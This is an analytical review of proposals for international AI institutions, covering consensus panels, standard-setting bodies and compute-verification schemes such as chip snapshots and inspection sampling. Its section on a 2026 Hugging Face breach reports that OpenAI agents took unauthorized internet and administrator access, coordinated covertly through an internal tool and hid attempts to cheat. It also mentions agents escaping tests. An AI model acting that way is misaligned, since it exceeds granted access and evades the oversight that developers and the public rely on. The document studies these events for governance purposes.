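The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in 2023 to keep international relations stable while AI changes quickly. Its nearest precedent is the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central bankers, finance ministries and financial supervisors from around the world. According to *International AI Institutions*, the new board would coordinate national regulators and standard-setting bodies and help stop technology companies from "hiding behind corporate domiciles". It might also govern open-source AI and block uploads of highly dangerous models.

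The board is meant for companies like the hypothetical one, whose business is spread over three countries. It could bring the three regulators together so that the company couldn't choose the mildest rules. But it would learn about the training run only if country B's regulator already knew. Its power over uploads would matter only after training, and only if the company published the model and the board acted before others had copied it.

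Maas and Villalobos similarly worry that the whole emergency model may respond too slowly once a dangerous system is in use. They still suggest studying the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency and the 1986 convention that requires states to give early notice of a nuclear accident. After AI agents escaped from tests in 2026, early notice looks like a function any list should include. The registry of containment failures that 463 experts requested in October of that year fits none of the eight functions well.

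Maas and Villalobos's larger scheme describes what each model does but doesn't rate the models against a common set of objectives. The July table is therefore more useful for understanding why someone would want a given model, though the larger scheme is better for finding out what people have proposed.

### Proposals that fit badly

The IAEA appears under four of the seven models. It coordinates nuclear policy, its safeguards department verifies compliance, its early-notification convention deals with emergencies, and its fuel bank gives states access to nuclear material under conditions. Ho and colleagues also use it twice, as a precedent for the Governance Organization and for the Collaborative. "An IAEA for AI" could therefore mean a body that verifies compliance or one that provides access to a resource under conditions. The meaning also depends on which period of the agency's history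 people have in mind. States gave it a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and extended its verification powers in 1997.

The Governance Organization is classified under two models because the researchers who proposed it did not decide whether it would monitor anyone. It would set standards, like the International Telecommunication Union, if it had no monitoring role. Under the most intrusive form of monitoring, it would send inspectors into data centers.

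The certifying body, IAIO, appears only under coordination, which is reasonable for an organization that would mainly check national regulation. But Trager and colleagues suggest that states could jointly restrict exports of AI inputs, such as specialized hardware, to jurisdictions without a certificate, and could make these restrictions a condition of certification. Readers who look for controls on compute only under enforcement would miss this one.

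Maas and Villalobos classify Marcus and Reuel's agency well. They place it under norm-setting, despite the word "agency" and the reference to the IAEA, because it would convene experts and develop tools. Their classification of Chowdhury's body is harder to defend. That body could order companies to stop using a model, yet they place it under coordination, beside bodies that would only harmonize policy. This isn't a mistake, since the coordination model allows for direct regulation, but it makes the category so broad that readers can infer little about a body's strength from its inclusion.

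MAGIC, a proposed consortium with a monopoly on the most advanced AI, is the hardest proposal to classify. Maas and Villalobos put it under joint research, along with an open, CERN-style scientific collaboration, though they explain that some joint projects would also exclude everyone else from the field. MAGIC should also be listed under enforcement, because this exclusion is what makes it unusual and it needs a worldwide moratorium above a compute threshold, which somebody must verify. The summary table lists the Atomic Development Authority, the model for such monopolies, under both categories.

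According to both papers, real institutions would mix types. Maas and Villalobos describe several hybrids, including an "integrated regulator" that combines coordination with verification and a "centralized control institution" that combines limits on the spread of AI with control over access. These hybrids fit the Governance Organization and much of MAGIC better than any single type does.

### How much the classifications can show

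The 49 proposals came from a small field with overlapping authorship, so agreement between the papers is weak evidence that a design is right. Robert Trager co-wrote the July classification and led the work on IAIO. He also co-wrote two other proposals in the review, one for a regime called "NPT+" and one in which the leading AI power shares its technology so that the others stop racing. Maas had joined Luke Kemp and others in a 2019 submission to a UN panel, and Kemp and his co-authors supply ideas for three of the seven models. Ho and his co-authors, who include Chowdhury, cite Chowdhury's *Wired* article as an example of the Governance Organization. Such overlap is not improper in a new field.

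Relying on precedent creates another bias. Microsoft convened a group to study ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC, FATF and the Financial Stability Board for lessons about AI, and these names recur throughout the literature. States managed to create and keep all of these organizations, so studying them can show how a successful body works but not much about why states failed to create others. Failures are better evidence for that. Ho and his co-authors mention the Biological Weapons Convention, for which states never agreed on a system of verification. AI shares a difficulty with biology, since the same laboratory can do both permitted and forbidden work.

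Neither classification assesses whether an institutional model works. Maas and Villalobos say they often did not assess effectiveness and recommend doing so next, including whether an institution reduces risk in practice as well as in law. They point to research on how states evade obligations while complying with the letter of a treaty. A state could report every data center above an agreed size and let its companies build several just below it. They also found most proposals too vague to show what an institution would need in order to do its job. This is the main limitation for compute monitoring, because a monitoring body's value depends on details such as who may enter a data center and how much notice they must give.

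### One central body or many

Neither paper settles how many institutions there should be. Cihon, Maas and Kemp had already addressed this question in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), where they examined the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to see when it helps to put an issue under a single organization. They treat centralization as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization covers most of international trade, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

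Their first argument for a central body is that it would have more power than separate ones. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged replacing refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer with substitutes that were potent greenhouse gases. No organization had authority over both ozone and climate, so states took decades to resolve the contradiction. They also argue that a central body is cheaper to take part in. Poor countries and campaign groups can't send experts to every meeting when a dozen organizations are discussing AI.

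But central bodies are slow to build and hard to change. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. At that pace, a treaty begun in 2023 would take effect in 2034. A single organization also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails in public, it can discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues also describe a dilemma between breadth and depth, because strict rules keep states from joining and rules that every state accepts are usually weak. Other considerations support both sides. When there are many organizations, for instance, a state can choose the weakest one, but campaigners can also leave a deadlocked forum for a better one, as they did to get a ban on landmines.

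They conclude that a well-designed central body could work better than a patchwork of organizations, but that locking in a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In 2020 they preferred to wait and monitor whether the existing organizations contradicted each other, worked together and filled the gaps.

Compute is one of the better candidates for centralization. Cihon and colleagues mention large-scale computing resources as one possible scope for a central body. They note that rules on computing power would affect almost every use of AI and that its supply is highly concentrated. Separate monitors could also disagree about simple facts. If two agencies estimated the size of the hypothetical training run and one used Nvidia's headline chip speed without adjusting it, that agency would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold in Biden's executive order, while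 the other would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is below it.

But states could solve this by agreeing on a common method of counting, which would not require a common inspectorate. Cihon and colleagues also caution against expecting too much from institutional structure, because the obstacle may be geopolitical. States with a technological lead have generally opposed treaties on autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare. Merging several weak organizations into one would not make those states more willing to open their data centers to inspection.

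### Later lists

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the interim report of the UN AI Advisory Body, also began with functions. It lists seven, which the UN (2023) presented as tasks for a potential institution. They include scanning the horizon for risks and coordinating the response to emergencies, which the July table omits. The report treats compute mainly as something to share. The UN wanted international cooperation on data, computing capacity and talent to help meet its development goals. Sharing compute is quite different from monitoring it, because a body that hands out computing time learns only about the users it supplies.

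The final version of *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN AI Advisory Body published in September 2024, grouped its recommendations by purpose. Together, the recommendations come close to a decentralized version of the seven models. They include the political forum that Ho and his co-authors had left out, but no enforcement body.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) instead proposes four institutions based on compute. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who had worked with Maas and Kemp on the 2019 submission, begins with national rules that depend on the amount of compute. These could include approval before training, reports on data center use, and checks before a model's release. An International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor the national systems. A Secure Chips Agreement, building on existing export controls, would limit the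 spread of advanced chips. The fourth institution is a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

The Secure Chips Agreement is a separate institution for controlling inputs, a function that had no institution of its own in July 2023. In the hypothetical case, country B's government would learn about the run from the data center's usage reports, and the agency would check whether country B enforced its rules. If country B refused to take part, it could presumably lose access to further chips under the agreement. That threat would depend on the few countries that make the chips and chipmaking machines keeping to the agreement even when their own companies wanted the sale.

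## Scientific consensus panels

A scientific consensus panel is a group of experts who assess the research on a subject and report to governments what researchers know, where they disagree and how strong the evidence is. The experts leave governments to decide how to respond. Designers of such panels often repeat the IPCC's motto that its work should be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". A panel therefore doesn't host negotiations, set rules or enforce them. Joining also requires little of a state, which gives up no authority over its companies and opens no data center to inspectors. This is probably the main reason states have already built two such panels for AI.

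### How the IPCC works and what an AI commission would copy

For each IPCC report, governments first agree on an outline. They and observer organizations then nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected bureau picks the authors. The authors read the published literature and write a draft, which outside experts review. A second draft goes to both experts and governments, and the authors have to respond to the comments. Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They can ask for different wording, but only if it remains consistent with the full scientific report. A full round of reports takes five to seven years.

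Ho and colleagues wanted their Commission on Frontier AI to copy much of this. Governments would found it, its main decision-making bodies would include members from all regions, and scientists would dominate its working groups. It would assess questions such as how regulation affects innovation, who receives the benefits of AI, and which capabilities of advanced systems could be used for harmful as well as peaceful purposes. If legitimacy mattered most, it could also adopt line-by-line approval, which would make it hard for a government to dismiss a sentence its own delegate had accepted but would also give every delegate a chance to weaken the sentence.

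The Commission would recruit differently from the IPCC and do more than assess research. Ho and colleagues wanted experts who work at the cutting edge of the technology and can keep reinterpreting it as it changes. Because there was so little research to assess, the Commission might also hold conferences, publish research agendas and write a conceptual framework to give scattered studies a common language, as the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity did. A difficulty is that many of these experts work for the companies whose products the Commission would assess.

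### Other designs from 2023

Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who also proposed the Geotechnology Stability Board, wanted a global scientific body to advise governments on basic questions such as what AI is and what policy problems it poses. According to *International AI Institutions*, they stressed that it should be scientifically and geopolitically independent, and expected its reports to inform negotiations. That independence is hard to reconcile with line-by-line approval, which gives every government influence over the text.

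Geoff Mulgan and co-authors proposed a Global AI Observatory, which would do six things:

- keep a standardized database of AI incidents from around the world
- keep a registry of crucial AI systems
- maintain a shared body of data and analysis on the AI industry
- run working groups on the effects of AI in critical areas
- help countries legislate and draft model laws for them
- publish an annual report on the state of AI, to focus global debate

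Only the working groups and the annual report closely resemble what the IPCC does. Through the database and the registry, the Observatory would also collect facts that nobody has published yet. This is its best idea, because a panel limited to published research has the same gaps as that research. The model laws are harder to justify because they are policy recommendations, and a government that disliked them would have a reason to distrust the data as well. Mulgan and his co-authors later made the Observatory one part of a larger framework, in which a separate technical organization would analyze which legal frameworks and standards were most widely accepted.

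In October 2023, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park, Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in the *Financial Times*. It would regularly evaluate the state of AI, its risks and how soon they might arrive. Like the IPCC, it would draw on other people's research. Its subject was narrower than the Commission's, which also included AI's potential for sustainable development. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists and other researchers, not diplomats, to run the panel.

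### The case for a panel

The argument for all of these bodies rests on three premises, which Ho and colleagues state more cautiously than this:

1. Experts disagree about what advanced AI will be able to do and how dangerous it is.
2. While experts disagree, states will not act together.
3. An internationally representative group of experts can reduce the disagreement.

Ho and colleagues pointed to experts' disagreement over whether AI could cause human extinction, and feared that such disputes would get worse as AI systems spread. Three years later, the UN's scientific panel described the same dispute in much the same terms. It reported that some experts find extinction plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and there is no reliable estimate.

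The claim that disagreement prevents collective action is much weaker. States signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, and a scientific panel then helped them tighten the treaty. The United States also led restrictions on chip exports to China without any agreed forecast of AI's dangers. Agreement also doesn't reliably produce action. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

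Ho and colleagues offer a better version of this premise, that some AI risks may require international action before they materialize. Before an accident, governments would have only forecasts to go on, and a forecast shared by experts from many countries would be more persuasive than one from a single laboratory. But acting early runs into what the UN panel itself calls an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to act, and by the time they have it, acting may no longer help. A government that would rather wait can also cite the panel's acknowledgment that experts disagree. Whether a panel speeds up action or excuses delay may depend on how well it explains that an uncertain danger can still justify precautions.

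The claim that a panel can reduce disagreement has attracted the most objections, and the two existing panels now provide some evidence about them.

### The two panels that exist

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Britain's technology ministry published the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026. The report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and does not recommend policies. Some 30 governments, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominated advisers who could comment on the drafts of the first full edition, but the writers decided the content. The report resembles the International Panel on AI Safety more than any other 2023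 design.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is closer to the Commission. The UN General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, following a recommendation by the advisory body that had declined to propose an agency. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General drew up a list of 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality, and all serve in a personal capacity. At their first meeting in March, they elected Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

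The panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it may write shorter briefs on subjects of its choice. Luke Kemp and his co-authors had suggested a similar arrangement years earlier, with a full assessment every three years and quick ones on special issues. The panel cannot set or enforce rules, and it may not deal with military uses of AI.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
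|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | Its bureau, from nominations | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Governments' part in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Comment through advisers | No approval |
| Subject | Climate change | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Time between main reports | Five to seven years | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |

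The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its reports. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Hickok and colleagues report that Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a network for building countries' AI capacity, a Global Fund for AI, and an initiative on environmental transparency there. None of these involves monitoring who trains large models.

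### How the objections have held up

The IPCC has a large body of research to summarize. The IPCC report that Ho and colleagues use for comparison had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, and it was only one of three volumes in that round, the one on physical science. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited fewer than 400 sources, including preprints and pages from AI companies' websites. The comparison is a little unfair, since the panel had about four months. But the panel listed many questions it could not answer with confidence, including some of the most important ones: whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how much it increases the risk of deliberately caused pandemics, and whether existing governance instruments work. The objection that there is too little research was therefore right, although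 such a list also helps researchers decide what to study next.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and co-authors raised a different objection while arguing for an Intergovernmental Panel on Information Technology, which would also cover search engines, online banking and social media. Climate researchers have rich data about a system they understand fairly well, while researchers who study digital technology often need data that companies can withhold. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors hoped that an intergovernmental panel would have enough standing to persuade companies to share it.

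The UN panel wrote that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill. The panel has no right to demand more. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel nevertheless based its claims about AI capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them. This is somewhat overstated, because the panel took its chart of test scores from Epoch AI, which does not develop frontier models. However, OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the three tests in the chart, so the chart is not fully independent of developers. Of all the objections, the one about closed data has the most support.

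Roberts doubted that AI governance was mature enough for a body like the IPCC, which governments founded only after almost two decades of international scientific assessments. AI has had much less preparation. France and Canada's 2018 panel became a partnership with broader aims, and the first edition of the safety report appeared only a year before the UN panel's members took their seats. The UN panel did draw on the safety report, citing its 2026 edition several times. But Bengio chaired the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and co-wrote the July 2023 paper that proposed the Commission, so governments should not treat agreement between the report and the UN panel as two independent findings.

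The evidence on politicization is mixed. Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between the experts and policymakers. They feared that government-nominated experts would be more exposed to political interests without an established discipline like climate science behind them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, scientists need freedom from political influence, and an institution that fails to balance these needs loses its authority.

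The UN panel has more formal independence than the IPCC. The United Nations states that the panel's findings need no UN review or approval, which addresses a complaint Tucker and colleagues made in July that it was unclear whether states could filter its reports. Politics has more influence over what the panel can study. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it left out those uses, along with chemical and biological risks where they concern the military.

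The panel has also said little about how its members settle disagreements. Its *Preliminary Report* represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, but readers can't tell which points were in dispute. Tucker and colleagues find this odd in a body whose mandate includes documenting disagreement. They also want it to publish its members' interests and the size of its donations. Its named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the panel keeps these declarations confidential, as the IPCC does. Publishing minority opinions would take little effort and would give governments more information than a text that leaves out disagreements. The critics don't oppose having a panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that recommended it.

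Scientists on the AI panels have mostly worked faster than was feared. Neither panel copied the IPCC's six-year cycle. A study cited by one panel found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow at least a thousandfold between one IPCC report and the next. At the UN panel's first meeting, Guterres gave it a few months to establish its methods and deliver an assessment (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The United Nations (2026) released the *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, and a comprehensive report is due in 2027.

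Ho and colleagues suspected that the pace of AI would require less formal panels with less political authority. Both panels gave up line-by-line approval and gained speed, but no government has committed to their findings. Governments also now move more slowly than the panels. The UN panel published its first brief in September 2026, and its findings should feed into the next Global Dialogue, which Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* dates to May 2027. In those eight months, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would at least double if the trend held.

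### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The September brief was about the July breach of Hugging Face. According to dpa-AFX's summary of the findings, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorized internet and administrator access. They coordinated through an internal software tool that was not designed for communication. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some concealed their attempts to cheat.

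Bengio explained the panel's interpretation in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to do so. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

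Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject most of this. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were to be expected. They also object to the panel's language. The panel cautioned that words like "seek" and "cheat" did not imply humanlike minds, but then wrote that some agents had "willingly" given up a reward to benefit the group. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson think such wording shifts blame from the company to the model. They would rely on corporate liability, which does not require settling whether AI might end in catastrophe.

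The two explanations are compatible, because a company can train an agent badly and also be negligent in containing it. The dispute matters because the explanations lead to different remedies. Liability would let Hugging Face sue and give OpenAI a reason to be more careful but, as the panel noted, it is less useful against a loss larger than any company could pay for. Research on training methods might prevent such a loss, but it would not hold OpenAI accountable for the July incident. The panel prescribed neither remedy, but by choosing this case and describing it mainly as a problem of misalignment, it made some laws look more relevant than others. Every panel has to make such choices, which is a good reason to publish how it makes them.

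It is too early to say whether the brief changed anything. On the day it appeared, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, and Guterres noted a call for states to explore an international institution with powers of verification, but the declaration can hardly have been a response to the brief. The panel deserves some credit for foresight, because it had written in the *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, that nobody could guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and that there was growing evidence of agents violating them.

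### What a panel would know about a training run

A consensus panel does no inspections, so it relies on what others publish about compute. The UN panel, citing a study of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, reported that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. These figures show how concentrated the industry is, but they do not cover clusters whose owners have kept them secret or show what anyone is training.

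While the hypothetical company trained its model in country B, the panel would know about the run only if the company announced it or a journalist found out. After the model went on sale in country C, the panel could cite an estimate of its training compute. If the company had disclosed the number of chips and the 90-day training time but not how efficiently the chips ran, the usual range of 30 to 50 percent utilization would give an estimate between 4.7 and 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would place the run above the European threshold and below the American one, but the estimate would depend on the company's own numbers and come too late for anyone to stop the training.

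The Global AI Observatory would do somewhat better because its registry of "crucial" systems might include the hypothetical model once enough people in country C depended on it, or earlier if the rules required registration before release. But the entry would contain only what the company had reported. If the company had trained the model for 150 days, passing 10²⁶ FLOP, it could hide this by reporting 90 days. The cloud provider's bills or the data center's electricity records in country B could show that the report was false, but the Observatory would have no right to see either.

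If a panel concluded that the run was dangerous, it could publish its reasons and hope that one of the three governments acted on them. It could do more for compute monitoring by advising on how to count FLOP, which chip speed to use, and how well the size of a training run predicts what a model can do. Governments would still need another body to turn that advice into a rule and check whether anyone followed it.

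## Organizations that set standards and monitor compliance

Ho and colleagues proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A scientific panel would do none of this work. Governments could run the organization alone or with companies and civil society groups.

The organization has two objectives, harmonizing regulation and monitoring compliance, which require different powers. Harmonizing regulation helps where states would accept similar rules but haven't agreed on any. A common standard saves each national regulator the work of deciding which safety measures are necessary. It also puts pressure on states that have no rules and makes later international agreements easier to draft. States have little reason to break such a standard in secret, since they adopt it largely for their own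 convenience. Monitoring compliance matters where a state could gain by promising strict rules and then letting its companies ignore them.

In the hypothetical case, a common standard would let the company run one set of safety tests for its home, country A, and its market, country C. The organization could write that standard without knowing anything about the data center in country B. But if country B attracted AI companies by promising not to ask what they trained, a standard alone would not reveal this, so somebody would have to check.

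If one organization both helps regulators and monitors their compliance, as ICAO does, a regulator that asks for help has to show its weaknesses to a body that may later report them.

### Three levels of monitoring

Ho and colleagues rank the forms of monitoring by how much they intrude on states, and expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

Self-reporting is the least intrusive way to monitor compliance. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each state sets its own target and reports on its progress. An AI equivalent would be a register in which developers enter their own training runs. If the rules required an entry before training began, the organization would learn about a run early, but it would rely on the company to report the run's size accurately. A company using 20,000 chips could claim to be using 3,000 so that the run appeared to be under the European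 threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Even so, self-reporting makes cheating harder. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents said it was for acid filtration. If cloud providers also had to report, the provider in country B would list 20,000 chips rented to the company, while the company would list only 3,000. The company could therefore cheat only with the provider's help.

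FATF, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization also review national authorities. For AI, reviewers would check whether country B requires data centers to report their largest customers, and whether its regulator has staff who can verify the reports. They would see the hypothetical run only if it appeared in the files they happened to read, and would be more likely to find that country B kept no such files.

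Reviews of countries, modeled on those of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), leave company secrets with the national regulator and show where a large training run could go unnoticed. But FATF reviews each country only once in several years, and at that pace a 90-day run could start and finish between two reviews. The certifying organization that Trager and his co-authors proposed would also assess countries, and those that failed would face trade penalties.

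At the most intrusive level, the organization would detect large data centers and send inspectors into them, as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities. Inspectors could count 20,000 H100s and calculate that the cluster could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. The count wouldn't show whether the chips were training one large model, training hundreds of small ones or simulating the climate, so inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips had computed.

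### How inspectors could check a training run

Shavit, then at Harvard, designed a system that would supply this evidence without giving inspectors a developer's data or models. It relies on records that the chips keep, proof of what the developer trained, and a directory of who owns each chip.

While a company trains a large model, each chip holds part of the model's parameters in memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip, save a snapshot of those parameters to the operator's storage and compute a hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The chip would keep the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The hash prevents the operator from later presenting different parameters, without revealing the real ones. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it could load a fake model just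 beforehand. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so the hypothetical run would leave about 180,000 snapshots.

The developer would have to supply a training transcript to account for every snapshot that inspectors find. The transcript contains the training data in the order it was used, the training settings, and copies of the model saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspectors would repeat only short stretches. If they start from one saved copy, train on the listed data and get a result close to the next saved copy, the transcript is probably genuine. They can't expect an exact match, because hardware noise makes identical runs produce different results.

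This check would run on chips that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The inspectors would learn the result without seeing the data. They could use the same chips to test whether the training run obeyed the rules, which could cover more than size. For instance, a rule could limit how well a model trained above a certain size may score on a test of hacking skills.

None of this works if the operator owns chips that the inspectors don't know about. Shavit therefore wants a consortium of governments to keep a directory that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its final owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometers or smaller, the kind that efficient AI training requires, so counting their output looked feasible. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory, check their serial numbers and records, and look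 for signs of tampering, in the data center or at a neutral site.

The number of chips they would need to examine is small. For a single round of inspections, Shavit's formula simplifies to:

chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − u × q)

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, u is the share of the owner's chips that the run uses, and q is the chance that one of those chips holds an incriminating snapshot. Suppose the rules forbid unapproved runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the cloud provider in country B owns 100,000 chips, and inspectors arrive on day 30. The run passed the threshold around day 15. Only snapshots taken after that are incriminating, because until then the company could have stopped without breaking the rules. A chip has a 78 percent chance of taking at least one snapshot in 15 days.

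With u = 0.2 and q = 0.78, the inspectors need to examine 14 chips for a 90 percent chance of catching the run, and 60 days of training would remain. If they had no idea where to look and sampled from 10 million chips worldwide, they would need to examine about 1,500.

A company that expected inspections could train on fewer chips for longer. Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to examine about 770 of an owner's 100,000 H100s a year to catch year-long runs of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 60 a year for runs of 1.3 × 10²⁶. He estimates that 232 inspectors would be enough to catch runs of the smaller size anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021, so an inspectorate of this size looks feasible, but twice as many chips would need about twice as many inspections unless the threshold rose too.

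The estimate also depends on trustworthy records, and much of what would make them trustworthy didn't exist in 2023. The transcripts were the weakest part. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods of proving who trained a model, and Shavit's problem is harder because the cheater has the genuine transcript to work from and might spend more on the forgery than on the training. Developers could make forgery more difficult by committing to their data in advance, but this works poorly for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts and the data doesn't exist beforehand. Reinforcement learning has become much more important for leading models since 2023, which has probably made this problem worse.

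Inspectors also had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modeling. Until they have one, Shavit would exempt some chips, and inspectors could then verify compliance only on the chips that owners submitted to monitoring. This is a serious loophole, since a company could train a forbidden model on its other chips. Finally, chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments may not be able to upgrade these chips or even find them.

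### What nuclear inspections suggest

Baker, who wrote his study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, looked at whether states had overcome comparable obstacles before. His main case is the IAEA's "safeguards", which check that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. States declare their nuclear material and where they keep it. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, take samples, attach seals and install cameras. They return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could make a weapon from the material. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion. The agency budgeted about $150 million for verification in 2022.

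The agency gained these powers gradually. Its first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, then expanded during the 1960s to cover all of a state's declared nuclear facilities. Comprehensive agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in the early 1970s, and nearly all states without nuclear weapons accepted them, but these agreements still concentrated on declared facilities. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb in buildings next to sites that inspectors had been visiting.

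States responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit nearly any location in a country under certain conditions. But each state decides whether to sign it. Of the 132 states that had both agreements in force in 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 for undeclared nuclear activities.

According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. However, the same safeguards failed to reveal secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The agency depends mainly on tips from national intelligence services to find such sites. Similarly, an AI inspectorate could probably check a declared data center thoroughly but miss an undeclared one, unless a government with satellites or spies told it where to look.

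Baker is cautiously optimistic that states could verify rules on very large training runs, because they have dealt with the likely objections before. One such objection is secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and under a later treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile beneath soft covers that hid their design. Counting chips without reading what is on them is a similar idea. Baker also roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centers would be no more than states accept for nuclear inspections.

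He thinks the most important preparations are for researchers to develop private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, and for states to set up an incomplete verification system early, with flexible powers that they can extend later. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits, some of which Baker acknowledges. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation, while AI chips are ordinary commercial goods. States also give AI security a lower priority than nuclear security and may accept less inconvenience for it. The strongest IAEA system has had no known major failure, but few states are known to have tested it.

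Another difference is that IAEA safeguards apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to inspect the United States and China, where companies train most of the largest models. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. In the late 1980s and 1990s, each side stationed 30 monitors outside missile factories in the other's territory to check everything leaving that was large enough to be a banned missile. Those treaties had two parties, each able to retaliate, so they are a better precedent for an agreement between the United States and China than for a worldwide agency.

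The IAEA reports serious cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and states, not inspectors, then decide how to respond. Some AI proposals would give inspectors stronger backing. According to *International AI Institutions*, Nindler suggested an enforcement agency that the Security Council could support with force in extreme cases, while Gutierrez preferred "red notice" alerts, which developers and states could contest before an arbitration board. The United States and China can both veto Security Council action, so Nindler's plan would be weakest against the two countries that matter most. An alert is milder, but a single state couldn't necessarily block it, because Gutierrez would have member states decide by supermajority.

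### Verification research since 2023

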